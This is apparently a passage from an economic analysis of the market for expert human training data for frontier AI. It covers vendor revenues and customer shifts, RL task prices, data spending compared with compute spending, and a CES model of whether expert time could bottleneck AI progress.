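Customers can leave a data vendor quickly, as Scale AI's did in 2025. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, valuing it at $29 billion, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI development. This gave Scale close ties to a competitor of the other developers it supplied. A vendor's project instructions can reveal which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, connects Google's reported plan to leave Scale with fears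 that such information would leak.

Contrary Research writes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, but Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in September 2025 that the company was still working with all four. Both could be true if the four came back but spent less, though Scale hasn't released figures that would show whether they did.

Scale's competitors gained immediately. Handshake's chief executive said that demand tripled overnight. Mercor's run rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September. Customers leaving Scale may explain part of this increase (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but not all of it, because Mercor's run rate had already nearly tripled in the three months before March. Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former employee had taken confidential documents about its customers, but later dropped the case and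 cannot sue again over the same claims.

Scale has since moved toward selling AI applications to companies and governments. It hired Francis deSouza from Google Cloud as chief executive in the summer of 2026. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) said in announcing the appointment that its data business was still gaining customers and served many of the major frontier developers, but did not name them. A December list of customers in *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (新浪财经, 2026) includes the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US defense department, but Meta is the only frontier developer on it.

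### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that programs use to connect to language models, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta paused all work with Mercor while it investigated. Five contractors sued Mercor over the alleged exposure of their personal data.

The pause lasted at least four months. 茄子, citing Wired, wrote in late July that Meta had not resumed work, and Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to a Next Web headline that month. In November, Foody wrote that Mercor had spent two years building data for "every frontier lab," which would be true whether or not Meta had come back.

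Contrary Research says that the breach briefly pushed developers toward Mercor's rivals, but Mercor's run rate still doubled in about four months, to $2 billion by the summer. Meta's previous spending is unknown, so it is impossible to say how much faster Mercor would have grown without losing Meta's business. The growth suggests that demand from the remaining developers was strong enough to outweigh the loss of a major one.

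### Adding up the market

In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay arguing for a huge expansion of data collection, Will DePue estimates total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. He doesn't say how he got the figure. His mention of Mercor's rumored $2 billion in revenue suggests that the estimate is for mid-2026.

The table provides a rough check on DePue's estimate. Mercor's June figure of $2 billion and the latest figure for every other vendor add up to about $7.4 billion. That total overstates Scale's data revenue. Scale told The Verge that its data and applications businesses each brought in nine figures, so data brought in less than $1 billion and the total falls to about $6.4 billion. Smaller vendors would add something to this. DePue's estimate is therefore about right for what vendors were billing at the time, but those billings differ in several ways from what developers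 spend on expert data.

The vendors' billings leave out work that developers do themselves, as DePue acknowledges. Cohere, an early customer of Surge, moved its data work in-house in 2023, and Uber did the same after dropping Scale. Meta relied heavily on synthetic data for Llama 4, which reduces what a developer pays vendors but isn't recorded as spending on experts. A lost contract doesn't always mean that a developer is replacing vendors with in-house work or synthetic data. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible.

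Vendors also buy from each other, so adding up their revenues overstates the market. In 2024, Scale hired software engineers through Mercor, and part of what Scale's customers paid for the engineers' work became Mercor's revenue. If a developer pays Scale $100 and Scale pays Mercor $60 of it, the two vendors together report $160 in gross revenue. Established vendors approached Handshake for experts before it entered the business itself. Nobody has published enough to say how common such subcontracting still is.

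Much of the work data vendors sell isn't expert work. Surge's million workers include generalists, and micro1 pays hundreds of people to record themselves handling household objects for robot training. Some vendors also sell the same dataset to several customers, so each sale adds to spending even though the expert is paid for the hours only once.

Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge a higher estimate, that developers were spending over $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. The vendors in the table account for a little over $4 billion that year, even with Scale's expected revenue counted in full. To reach $10 billion, developers would have to spend more on in-house work, licensing and unlisted vendors combined than on the best-known vendors. That's possible, but the estimate comes from people who work in or invest in the industry.

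Commercial market reports underestimate the market. One that Contrary Research cites values data labeling at $2.6 billion in 2026, less than the combined run rates of Mercor and Handshake. Contrary Research's own estimate is $35 billion to $70 billion, five to ten times what the vendors bill. It starts with the roughly $700 billion that large technology companies are investing in 2026, then multiplies by 50%, for the share of AI companies' expenses that goes to compute, and by 10 to 20%, for spending on data relative to compute. An estimate that high needs better support. The calculation applies AI developers' ratios to the investments of cloud companies, which buy data centers to serve many kinds of customers, and the last ratio comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data.

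### The forecast for 2030

DePue expects developers to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. To reach $100 billion from $7 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow 94% a year. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable," but tenfold growth, or 78% a year, would bring spending to only $70 billion.

The market may have grown about that fast recently. Surge, Scale and Invisible together had $2.2 billion in revenue in 2024, and growth from there to $7 billion in two years is also 78% a year. The true rate was probably lower, because other vendors were already selling data in 2024. So even the tenfold version assumes the market will keep growing at its recent rate until it is ten times as large.

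Data spending would not reach $100 billion by 2030 if it grew only as fast as computing budgets. Large technology companies' capital spending, much of it on AI data centers, is rising 56%, from $448 billion in 2025 to around $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would exceed $4 trillion a year by 2030. Data spending that grew just as fast would reach about $42 billion. For it to reach $100 billion, developers would have to more than double their spending on data relative to compute.

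DePue thinks they will, because he expects developers to come to see data as equal in importance to compute. His forecast also seems to cover more than his starting figure of $7 billion, which is what vendors receive. His case for $100 billion includes licensing private archives and projects like Anthropic's scanning of books. Some of the growth he predicts could therefore come from buying existing records rather than more hours of expert work.

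## What does expert data cost, and how does that compare with compute?

Expert time is expensive by the hour, but AI developers spend much less on it than on compute. A developer pays a vendor around $130 for an hour of a typical contractor's work, and from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars for a finished RL task. In 2026, developers as a group pay data vendors roughly 8 to 11 cents for every dollar of compute they use for research and training. Other estimates of that ratio are many times higher, mostly because they include different kinds of compute.

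### What an hour costs

Published rates for data work run from about $1 to $150 an hour. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites $1 to $50 an hour for annotation work of every kind in 2023. The former bankers on OpenAI's Project Mercury earned $150 an hour. Mercor's average is $85, but it covers very different jobs. Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT’s expertise is now valued at $10 billion* describes a workforce that includes lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists. Some of them give expert feedback, while other contractors label images or write sentences. A specialist physician probably earns well above the average, though Mercor doesn't break it down by profession.

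Mercor keeps 30 to 40% of what it bills developers, so a developer pays $121 to $142 for work that earns the contractor $85. If the supplier on Project Mercury kept the same share, OpenAI paid $214 to $250 for each hour of a banker's work.

The vendor's share covers managing experts and checking their work as well as finding them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer AI developer described the work as keeping contractors motivated and making sure they don't just hand in a chatbot's answers. A developer that hires its own experts has to do this work itself, so it saves less than the vendor's full 30 to 40% margin. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house human data team, partly to get more data for the same money, and that xAI has employed its own "AI tutors" since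 it launched. Developers also bring the work in-house to keep their training priorities secret, and because their own staff are the experts when the subject is AI research.

A rubric that takes ten hours costs $850 in pay and about $1,300 with the vendor's margin. People in the data industry told The Verge that orders can reach 100,000 rubrics, which would cost about $130 million at that price.

Tests of professional skill take similar amounts of time. OpenAI's GDPval contains more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a fictitious person's tax return, from 44 occupations. OpenAI wrote them with experts who had 14 years of experience on average, and according to Kourabi and Patel, many take a person several hours. If the average is five hours and an hour costs $130, one expert solution to each of 1,000 tasks would cost $650,000. Writing the tasks, reviewing them and having experts compare models'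 answers with people's might triple that, to about $2 million. That is expensive for a test, but a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025.

Answering an existing question is much cheaper than producing a new one. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of an expert's answer by multiplying the time a problem takes by an hourly rate, taken from payments in earlier studies or from markets such as private tutoring. For each problem, the paper records either this cost or a model's expected cost per correct answer, whichever is lower. The highest average for any model is therefore a minimum for what experts alone would cost. That minimum is about $25 for a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and $15 for a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Even these figures assume that the expert nearly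 always answers correctly.

### What tasks and environments cost

The best public prices for RL tasks come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026. They spoke with nine people on calls and got written answers from nine more, while another four only checked the findings. The eighteen who gave information aren't a representative sample of a secretive trade, and they reported prices they had seen without showing contracts. But a researcher on the buying side and a founder on the selling side gave the same price range for tasks, which makes it less likely that either was exaggerating.

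| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RL task | $200–$2,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 | A founder, who called it rare |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One contract | $300,000–$500,000, or over $1 million a quarter | A researcher; a founder |
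| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

Developers spread the price of an environment over many tasks, which makes the price less important. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, while a $20,000 copy of a website with 200 tasks adds $100. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of the order for 100,000 rubrics.

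Task prices also give a rough idea of how much expert time goes into each task. At $130 an hour, $200 buys about an hour and a half, and $2,000 buys about 15 hours. An hour and a half is too little for one analyst to write a hard problem, a second to solve it blind and someone to read through the model's suspicious successes. The cheapest tasks must therefore be simple, or be produced largely by software or lower-paid workers, or go without some of the checks. Poor checks can cost more than they save, because a faulty task can waste the compute used to train on it. Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task.

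Exclusivity raises the price of a task without adding any expert time. A vendor that sells to only one developer gives up sales to the others. About five companies account for most spending, so the vendor would have to charge roughly four or five times as much to make up for the lost sales. A developer that pays $5,000 for an exclusive task may therefore be getting the same work that a rival could have bought without exclusivity for $1,000.

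Prices may also be too low to last. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably hoping that competition will turn some kinds of environment into a cheap commodity. They add that a lively market attracts investors, who subsidize the vendors' prices. If so, today's prices understate the cost of making a task.

### Did data cost more than compute in 2024?

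In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labeling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

The estimate of labeling costs is the sum of the major vendors' revenues, including those of Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The compute estimate is the sum of the reported training costs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. According to a footnote, the compute estimate includes only the final training runs.

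The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute to make a model. Before that run, the developer experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share for three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million (9.6%) on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose R&D compute spending. These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the models' size and assumptions about chip prices and efficiency.

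The table redoes Zhu and Kang's comparison with different denominators. Scale's $870 million and Surge's $1.2 billion make up nearly all of the 2024 labeling bill of about $2.1 billion. That bill is 3.1 times the cost of the six final runs, which implies that the runs cost about $0.7 billion.

| Compute counted, 2024 | Amount | Labeling bill divided by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of the six models | $0.7B | 3.1 |
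| OpenAI's final runs only | $0.5B | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute only | $5B | 0.42 |
| R&D compute behind the six models, if final runs were 22.6% of it | $3B | 0.70 |
| R&D compute behind the six models, if final runs were 9.6% of it | $7B | 0.30 |

Labeling costs less than R&D compute in every case. The two OpenAI rows overstate labeling's relative cost because they compare what all developers paid the vendors with what OpenAI alone spent on compute. Even if OpenAI had been the vendors' only customer, it would have spent more than twice as much on R&D compute as on labeling.

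Zhu and Kang's labeling total doesn't measure marginal cost, meaning the cost of training one more model once the research is finished. They could reply that marginal cost was what interested them, which would be reasonable, but only their compute total is limited to six successful runs. Their labeling total is a year of vendor revenue, which includes labels for experiments, abandoned models and customers outside frontier AI. A developer can also reuse much of the data it bought for one model in the next. A marginal comparison would have to exclude all of these labeling costs.

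The labeling total is also uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion rather than at $870 million, which would raise the total by about a quarter. Even then, labeling would have cost about half as much as OpenAI's R&D compute alone.

### Did labeling costs grow 88-fold?

Zhu and Kang also reported that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while the compute costs of final runs grew by a factor of 1.3. If the whole market had grown as fast as those labeling costs, its 2023 total would have been $2.1 billion divided by 88, or about $24 million.

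Scale alone almost certainly sold more in 2023 than the supposed market total of $24 million. OpenAI was buying preference judgments through Scale in 2019, and hired some of InstructGPT's contractors through it. Scale's revenue was $870 million in 2024, so if it was at most $24 million in 2023, it grew at least 36-fold in a year. Zhu and Kang quote Scale's forecast of $2 billion for 2025, which is growth of 2.3 times. If Scale had also grown 2.3 times in 2024, its 2023 revenue would have been about $380 million, or 16 times the supposed total for the whole market.

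Given the ratio of 3.1 in 2024, the two growth rates also imply that labeling cost less than 5% as much as final runs in 2023. A nearly 70-fold rise in the ratio in one year would be odd, because developers had been paying people for demonstrations and preference judgments since before ChatGPT.

Zhu and Kang explain that the factor of 88 is "largely driven by Mercor" and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor's run rate at the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than 2% of the market, so it was too small to account for most of the growth in the vendors' combined revenue. Zhu and Kang don't show the calculation, but averaging the vendors' separate growth rates would explain the result, because a company that grows several hundredfold from almost nothing will dominate the average. Either way, the factor of 88 reflects Mercor's first year of rapid growth and is weak evidence of what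 developers were spending.

### Two models with published training costs

Zhu and Kang's other evidence comes from two models whose developers published both the compute cost of training and the amount of training data. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 samples for RL. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions in plain language into database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example cost $100. At that price, the data for MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute, and the data for SkyRL-SQL would have cost $60,000, 167 times as much.

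Their arithmetic is right, and $100 is a modest price for a commissioned task, since Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual minimum at $200. They also point out that data would still cost more than compute even at a tenth of their guessed price. The price would have to fall further, to $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL, for the two costs to be equal.

The weak point is the assumption that people were paid to make the examples. Zhu and Kang note that MiniMax's technical report gives no labeling costs, and that their price applies only if people, rather than another model, labeled the data. Developers have cheaper sources, such as the pipelines that turn GitHub projects into tens of thousands of coding tasks with almost no new expert work. Denain and Wu also cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's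 model, to train on. Their account doesn't link those exchanges to MiniMax-M1, but a company that collects data this way doesn't rely on paying $100 for every example.

MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its filings. If it did pay $14 million for labeling, that would equal about a tenth of its compute spending in that period. The $500,000 of compute in Zhu and Kang's comparison equals about 0.35% of that spending.

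Nobody can build a language model from scratch for $360, so SkyRL-SQL's developers must have started from a model that someone else had paid to train. For a small team in that position, compute is nearly free and commissioned data would be the main expense. A frontier developer also has to pay for the starting model and the research behind it.

### What if developers paid for all their text?

Kandpal and Raffel give far higher figures than Zhu and Kang. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated that the training text was worth 10 to 1,000 times what it cost to train the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above their general range.

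These figures are replacement costs, meaning what a developer would have to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They write 1,800 words an hour, so a thousand words cost $2.14. At that rate, 10 trillion words would cost about $21 billion.

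Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions to underestimate the cost. Their method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. Even at this low estimate, paying writers for the text would cost eight of the ten companies they examined more than 10% of annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it.

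Kandpal and Raffel argue that fairness requires paying the people whose writing goes into a model, and they try to estimate how much those people are owed. Developers take most of this text from the web for free, so it hardly appears in their budgets. A court order to pay the writers could cost developers billions without changing how many experts are available, and a shortage of expert hours could slow AI progress even if web text stayed free.

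Expert data could never replace web text at a similar scale. If vendors pay experts 65% of the $7 billion they bill each year, at an average of $85 an hour, they buy about 54 million hours of work. Experts typing for all those hours at Kandpal and Raffel's rate of 30 words a minute would write about 96 billion words, or roughly 1% of a 10-trillion-word corpus. Developers can afford $85 an hour only because a small amount of expert work has a large effect in post-training.

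### Compute spending in 2026

Compute budgets have grown so much since 2024 that Zhu and Kang's figures, even when corrected, are out of date. A current comparison of expert data with compute has to separate R&D from serving customers, because expert data goes into making models, whereas serving costs depend on how many people use them. OpenAI's cost of running its models for users quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, but that increase doesn't affect how much data it needs.

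OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies about $17 billion for 2025, which OpenAI split roughly evenly between R&D and serving. Leaked accounts loosely support that estimate. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's total 2025 costs at $34 billion and say close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If the even split holds in 2026, R&D compute will come to about $25 billion, compared with an earlier projection of $19 billion cited by Barber and Denain.

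Anthropic's figures are better because it has filed to go public. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The remaining $5.93 billion or more, about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

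Anthropic then spent $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra. About $5 billion of that was for compute rented at short notice, which costs more per unit. Anthropic rents this way when customer demand exceeds its existing capacity, so much of the extra compute may have gone to serving customers.

This makes R&D spending for the year hard to estimate. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's total for 2026 will be about $29 billion. R&D compute would then come to about $19 billion if two-thirds still goes to R&D, or about $12 billion if all the short-notice compute goes to customers and R&D gets two-thirds of the rest.

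| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, 2025 | about $17B | $7.3B |
| R&D compute, 2025 | $8B–$9.5B | about $4.1B |
| All compute, 2026 | about $50B | about $29B |
| R&D compute, 2026 | $19B–$25B | $12B–$19B |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's R&D figure for 2025 from press reports published before the filing. In the same estimate, R&D and serving compute together came to $6.8 billion, a little below the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later disclosed.

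### The vendors' share

OpenAI and Anthropic will together spend $31 billion to $44 billion on R&D compute in 2026. The $7 billion that all developers pay data vendors is 16 to 23% of that, but the ratio for the whole industry is lower because Google, Meta and others also buy data and have large computing budgets. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 48% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading American developers. If the other three spend on R&D compute in proportion to their capacity, the five together will spend $65 billion to $92 billion, and the $7 billion paid to vendors will be 8 to 11% of that.

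Anthropic's plans suggest a similar ratio. Its leaders discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year that began in September 2025. Its R&D compute probably cost $11 billion to $14 billion over roughly the same period, so $1 billion for environments would equal 7 to 9% of that. Anthropic hasn't said whether it spent the money, and it also buys other kinds of expert data. Turing's chief executive puts all data spending somewhat higher, at 10 to 20%.

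Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than data vendors' revenue, whereas Zhu and Kang expected labeling costs to keep rising quickly and thought growth in compute costs might slow. Vendors' revenue grew from about $2.1 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2026, or about 83% a year, and slightly less if the 2024 total includes smaller vendors such as Invisible. Over the same period, Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic spent 329% more on compute in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of $14.4 billion.

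Spending on data must therefore have fallen relative to spending on compute. In 2024, labeling cost 28% of the about $7.4 billion spent on OpenAI's R&D compute and all of Anthropic's compute. The comparable figure for 2026 is the 16 to 23% above. The actual fall was probably larger, because the 2024 figure counts Anthropic's serving costs as R&D and leaves out the smaller data vendors.

### Staff, synthetic data and the expert share

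Besides paying vendors, developers employ people to design data projects, write tasks and check what vendors deliver. OpenAI also runs its own platform for contractors, Feather. No developer reports what this in-house work costs, but the Chinese filings include total staff costs, which in 2025 were about 34% of R&D compute costs at MiniMax and about 39% at Z.ai.

If the five American developers spend 35% as much on staff as on R&D compute, their combined budget for compute, staff and data vendors is about $95 billion to $131 billion. Vendors receive 5 to 7% of it. If a tenth of staff costs also goes to making data, human data's share of the budget rises to 8 to 10%. The tenth is a guess, but doubling it would raise the share to only 10 to 12%.

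Some spending on compute is also spending on data, because developers use compute to generate synthetic examples and to run models on new tasks to see how hard the tasks are. Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation as part of R&D compute but don't give its share. If it were a tenth of that compute, it would cost $6.5 billion to $9 billion a year, about as much as all the vendors bill. Data of all kinds would then make up about 15 to 17% of the budget, with no increase in spending on experts.

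Experts receive less than any of these shares suggest, because contractors get 60 to 70% of what vendors bill, or about $4.2 billion to $4.9 billion, and many contractors are generalists. If every contractor's pay doubled and developers bought the same number of hours, the developers' R&D budgets would rise by only 3 to 5%.

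## When would expert time limit how fast capability grows?

A cheap input can still limit production if nothing can replace it. By the rough estimates above, the leading American developers spend 8 to 10% of their model-making budgets on human data. That share alone doesn't show whether progress would slow if compute kept growing and expert hours did not. That depends on how well compute can replace expert data and how fast a developer's existing data loses its value. Economists have a standard formula for how well one input replaces another, but nobody has measured its key number for expert data.

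### How easily can compute replace expert data?

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is compute, H is expert data, and Y is output, here an index of how capable a developer's models are. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to expert data. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

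If expert data becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing developer will raise its ratio of compute to expert data by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × H^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas case.

The table assumes that a is 0.9, that both inputs start at 1, and that compute then rises 100-fold while expert data stays fixed. In every row, expert data's share of total input spending (its cost share) starts at 10%. The last column assumes that each input's price equals what its last unit adds to output.

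| σ | ρ | Output after the 100-fold rise in compute | Output with unlimited compute | Expert data's cost share after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 83 | no limit | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63 | no limit | 10% |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 49 | 100,000 | 22% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 9 | 10 | 92% |

In the bottom row, ρ is −1, so output is 1/(0.9/C + 0.1/H). The rise in compute shrinks the first term from 0.9 to 0.009, but the second stays at 0.1, so output is 1/0.109, or 9.2. Even infinite compute would only remove the first term, leaving output at 1/0.1, or 10.

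The table shows that expert data can be a complement to compute without being a bottleneck, although people who call it a complement often mean that it will be one. How much it limits output depends on how far below 1 the elasticity σ is. At σ = 0.83, the inputs are complements and output has a ceiling, but the ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level, and a second 100-fold increase in compute would raise output from 49 to about 1,190. At σ = 0.5, the second increase would raise it only from 9.2 to 9.99.

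The ceiling also depends on expert data's initial share of costs. At σ = 0.5 it is the reciprocal of that share, so a 5% share would let output rise 20-fold, compared with 10-fold for a 10% share.

Y has no natural unit, so an output of 49 doesn't mean the model is 49 times as capable, and converting Y into test scores would require another curve. The formula assumes σ is the same at every scale, which is doubtful for RL tasks. Extra attempts can make up for a shortage of tasks only while the model sometimes succeeds, so compute may replace expert work easily up to some point and hardly at all beyond it.

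### What spending shares can reveal

The last column of the table suggests a test. If the slower-growing input takes a rising share of spending, the inputs are complements. If its share falls, they are substitutes. For a cost-minimizing developer, the formula gives

spending on H / spending on C = [(1 − a)/a] × (H/C)^ρ

Payments to data vendors fell from about 28% of comparable compute spending in 2024 to around 20% in 2026. If compute grew three times as much as expert data over those two years, the equation gives a σ of about 1.4, which would make compute a fairly good substitute for expert data.

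That supposition is hard to check because vendors sometimes publish revenue but not hours, and the price of an average hour has probably changed as specialists joined the crowd workers. Quality has changed too. An hour spent on a well-checked RL task in 2026 may improve a model more than an hour spent choosing between two chatbot answers in 2024. If quality-adjusted expert data grew twice as much as compute, the same fall in spending would give a σ of about 0.67, and the inputs would be complements.

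New techniques are a further complication because they change the weight a. After o1, developers wanted both far more RL tasks and far more compute to run the attempts. A change in relative spending could come from that shift rather than from how well one input replaces the other.

The test is still some evidence against combining strong complementarity with the view that expert data has lagged far behind compute. Suppose σ is 0.5 and expert data has lagged behind compute by a factor of three. Relative spending on data should then have tripled, from 28% to 84%. For it to fall to 20% instead, new techniques would have had to cut the relative weight of expert data by a factor of about four while developers were building whole training programs around RL tasks, which seems unlikely. Strong complementarity fits the spending figures better if the useful supply of expert data has roughly kept up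 with compute so far.

All of this assumes that developers can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. ryan_greenblatt (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an AI Alignment Forum post. Companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but they would struggle to expand spending on RL environments quickly and still spend the money well. If so, a low share of spending could reflect a shortage, with developers leaving money unspent because they can't find enough good work to buy.

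Spending is also a poor measure of quantity because data is nonrival. As Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, one developer's use of a dataset doesn't leave less of it for others. Resales and exclusive deals can therefore raise spending without adding any expert hours.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas want data on which datasets each AI company trains on, how well its models perform and how much revenue they earn, but they note that none is public. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that one of the biggest unknowns is the share of R&D spending that goes to people, data and each kind of compute, and they ask AI companies to release these figures. They would help, but the cost-share test would also need a count of expert hours or useful tasks.

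### A stock that goes out of date

H in the formula stands for everything a developer can train on, and most of that may come from earlier years. Expert data is therefore a stock, like a library, and expert hours are the flow that adds to it:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + qL(t)

S is the number of useful tasks a developer has, L is the number of expert hours it buys in a year, q is the number of useful tasks each hour produces, and δ is the fraction of S that goes out of date each year. A task can go out of date because models now always pass it, its answer has leaked, or training methods have changed. Forethought adds that AI systems may eventually reorganize AI research, which would make environments built around today's ways of working less useful.

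Suppose a developer buys 10 million expert hours a year (L). If each useful task takes 10 hours, including checks and rejected drafts, the developer produces 0.1 tasks per hour (q), or one million a year. Suppose also that half the stock of tasks goes out of date each year (δ = 0.5). Starting from nothing, the developer has one million tasks after one year, 1.5 million after two and 1.75 million after three. The stock levels off at two million, when one million tasks go out of date each year and one million are added. In general, it levels off at qL/δ.

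From then on, the developer has to buy 10 million hours a year just to stay at two million tasks. If better software cuts the time per task from 10 hours to 5, q doubles to 0.2. With the same expert hours, the stock rises to 3 million after one year and 3.5 million after two, and settles at 4 million. Halving δ to 0.25 instead also brings the stock to 4 million, but more slowly, because it preserves old tasks rather than adding new ones.

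A single improvement in q raises the level of the stock but doesn't keep it growing. In the long run, the stock grows at the combined growth rate of q and L, so expert data can keep growing while expert hours stay flat, as long as q keeps rising. ryan_greenblatt expects methods for making environments to keep improving, and thinks this could raise the environments' quality more than higher spending would. ryan_greenblatt also predicts that these improvements will carry over less well than other kinds of algorithmic progress to models several years later.

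Better learning methods can also help a model learn more from each task. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting," meaning that it lets a developer get more out of the same data. In the production function, this has the same effect as multiplying H. If this is also true of expert data, a fixed stock of tasks would support more capability each year.

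However, compute growth may reduce the stock of tasks. A developer with more compute trains better models sooner, and these pass existing tasks sooner, which raises δ. At a δ of 0.75, a million new tasks a year would support a stock of only 1.33 million. The simple production function omits this effect because it treats the two inputs as independent.

Putting the stock into the production function shows when expert time would slow growth. Suppose compute triples every year while the stock of expert data grows by 30% a year, perhaps because hours stay flat and q rises by 30% a year. Both inputs start at 1, and a is again 0.9.

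| σ | Growth of output in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180% | 196% | 200% |
| 1 | 176% | 176% | 176% |
| 0.83 | 174% | 156% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 165% | 51% | 30% |

Whenever σ is below 1, growth eventually falls to the rate of the slower input, but how long that takes depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, output growth drops below 100% a year in less than three years. At σ = 0.83, it takes about 13 years, and after 13 years of tripling compute, most forecasts of AI progress would be wrong for other reasons. At these growth rates, expert time would be a serious near-term limit only if σ were well below 0.83.

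### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

The best-known argument that compute and expert data are complements comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) estimates what a developer spends on compute for each training task, starting from the length of an attempt. A model solving a problem from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, produced about 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 100,000 on the newer RL tasks that Erdil and colleagues had worked with. Epoch AI had found that the length of these transcripts was growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt a year later.

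They then took a price of $15 per million tokens, which xAI was charging customers for output from its Grok 4 model, and 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

That is the compute cost of using one task in one training run. Developers reuse tasks across experiments and production runs. Erdil and colleagues assumed five uses, which brings the total to $2,400. With the 100,000-token attempts of the time, the total for five uses would be $480, which matches their advice that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

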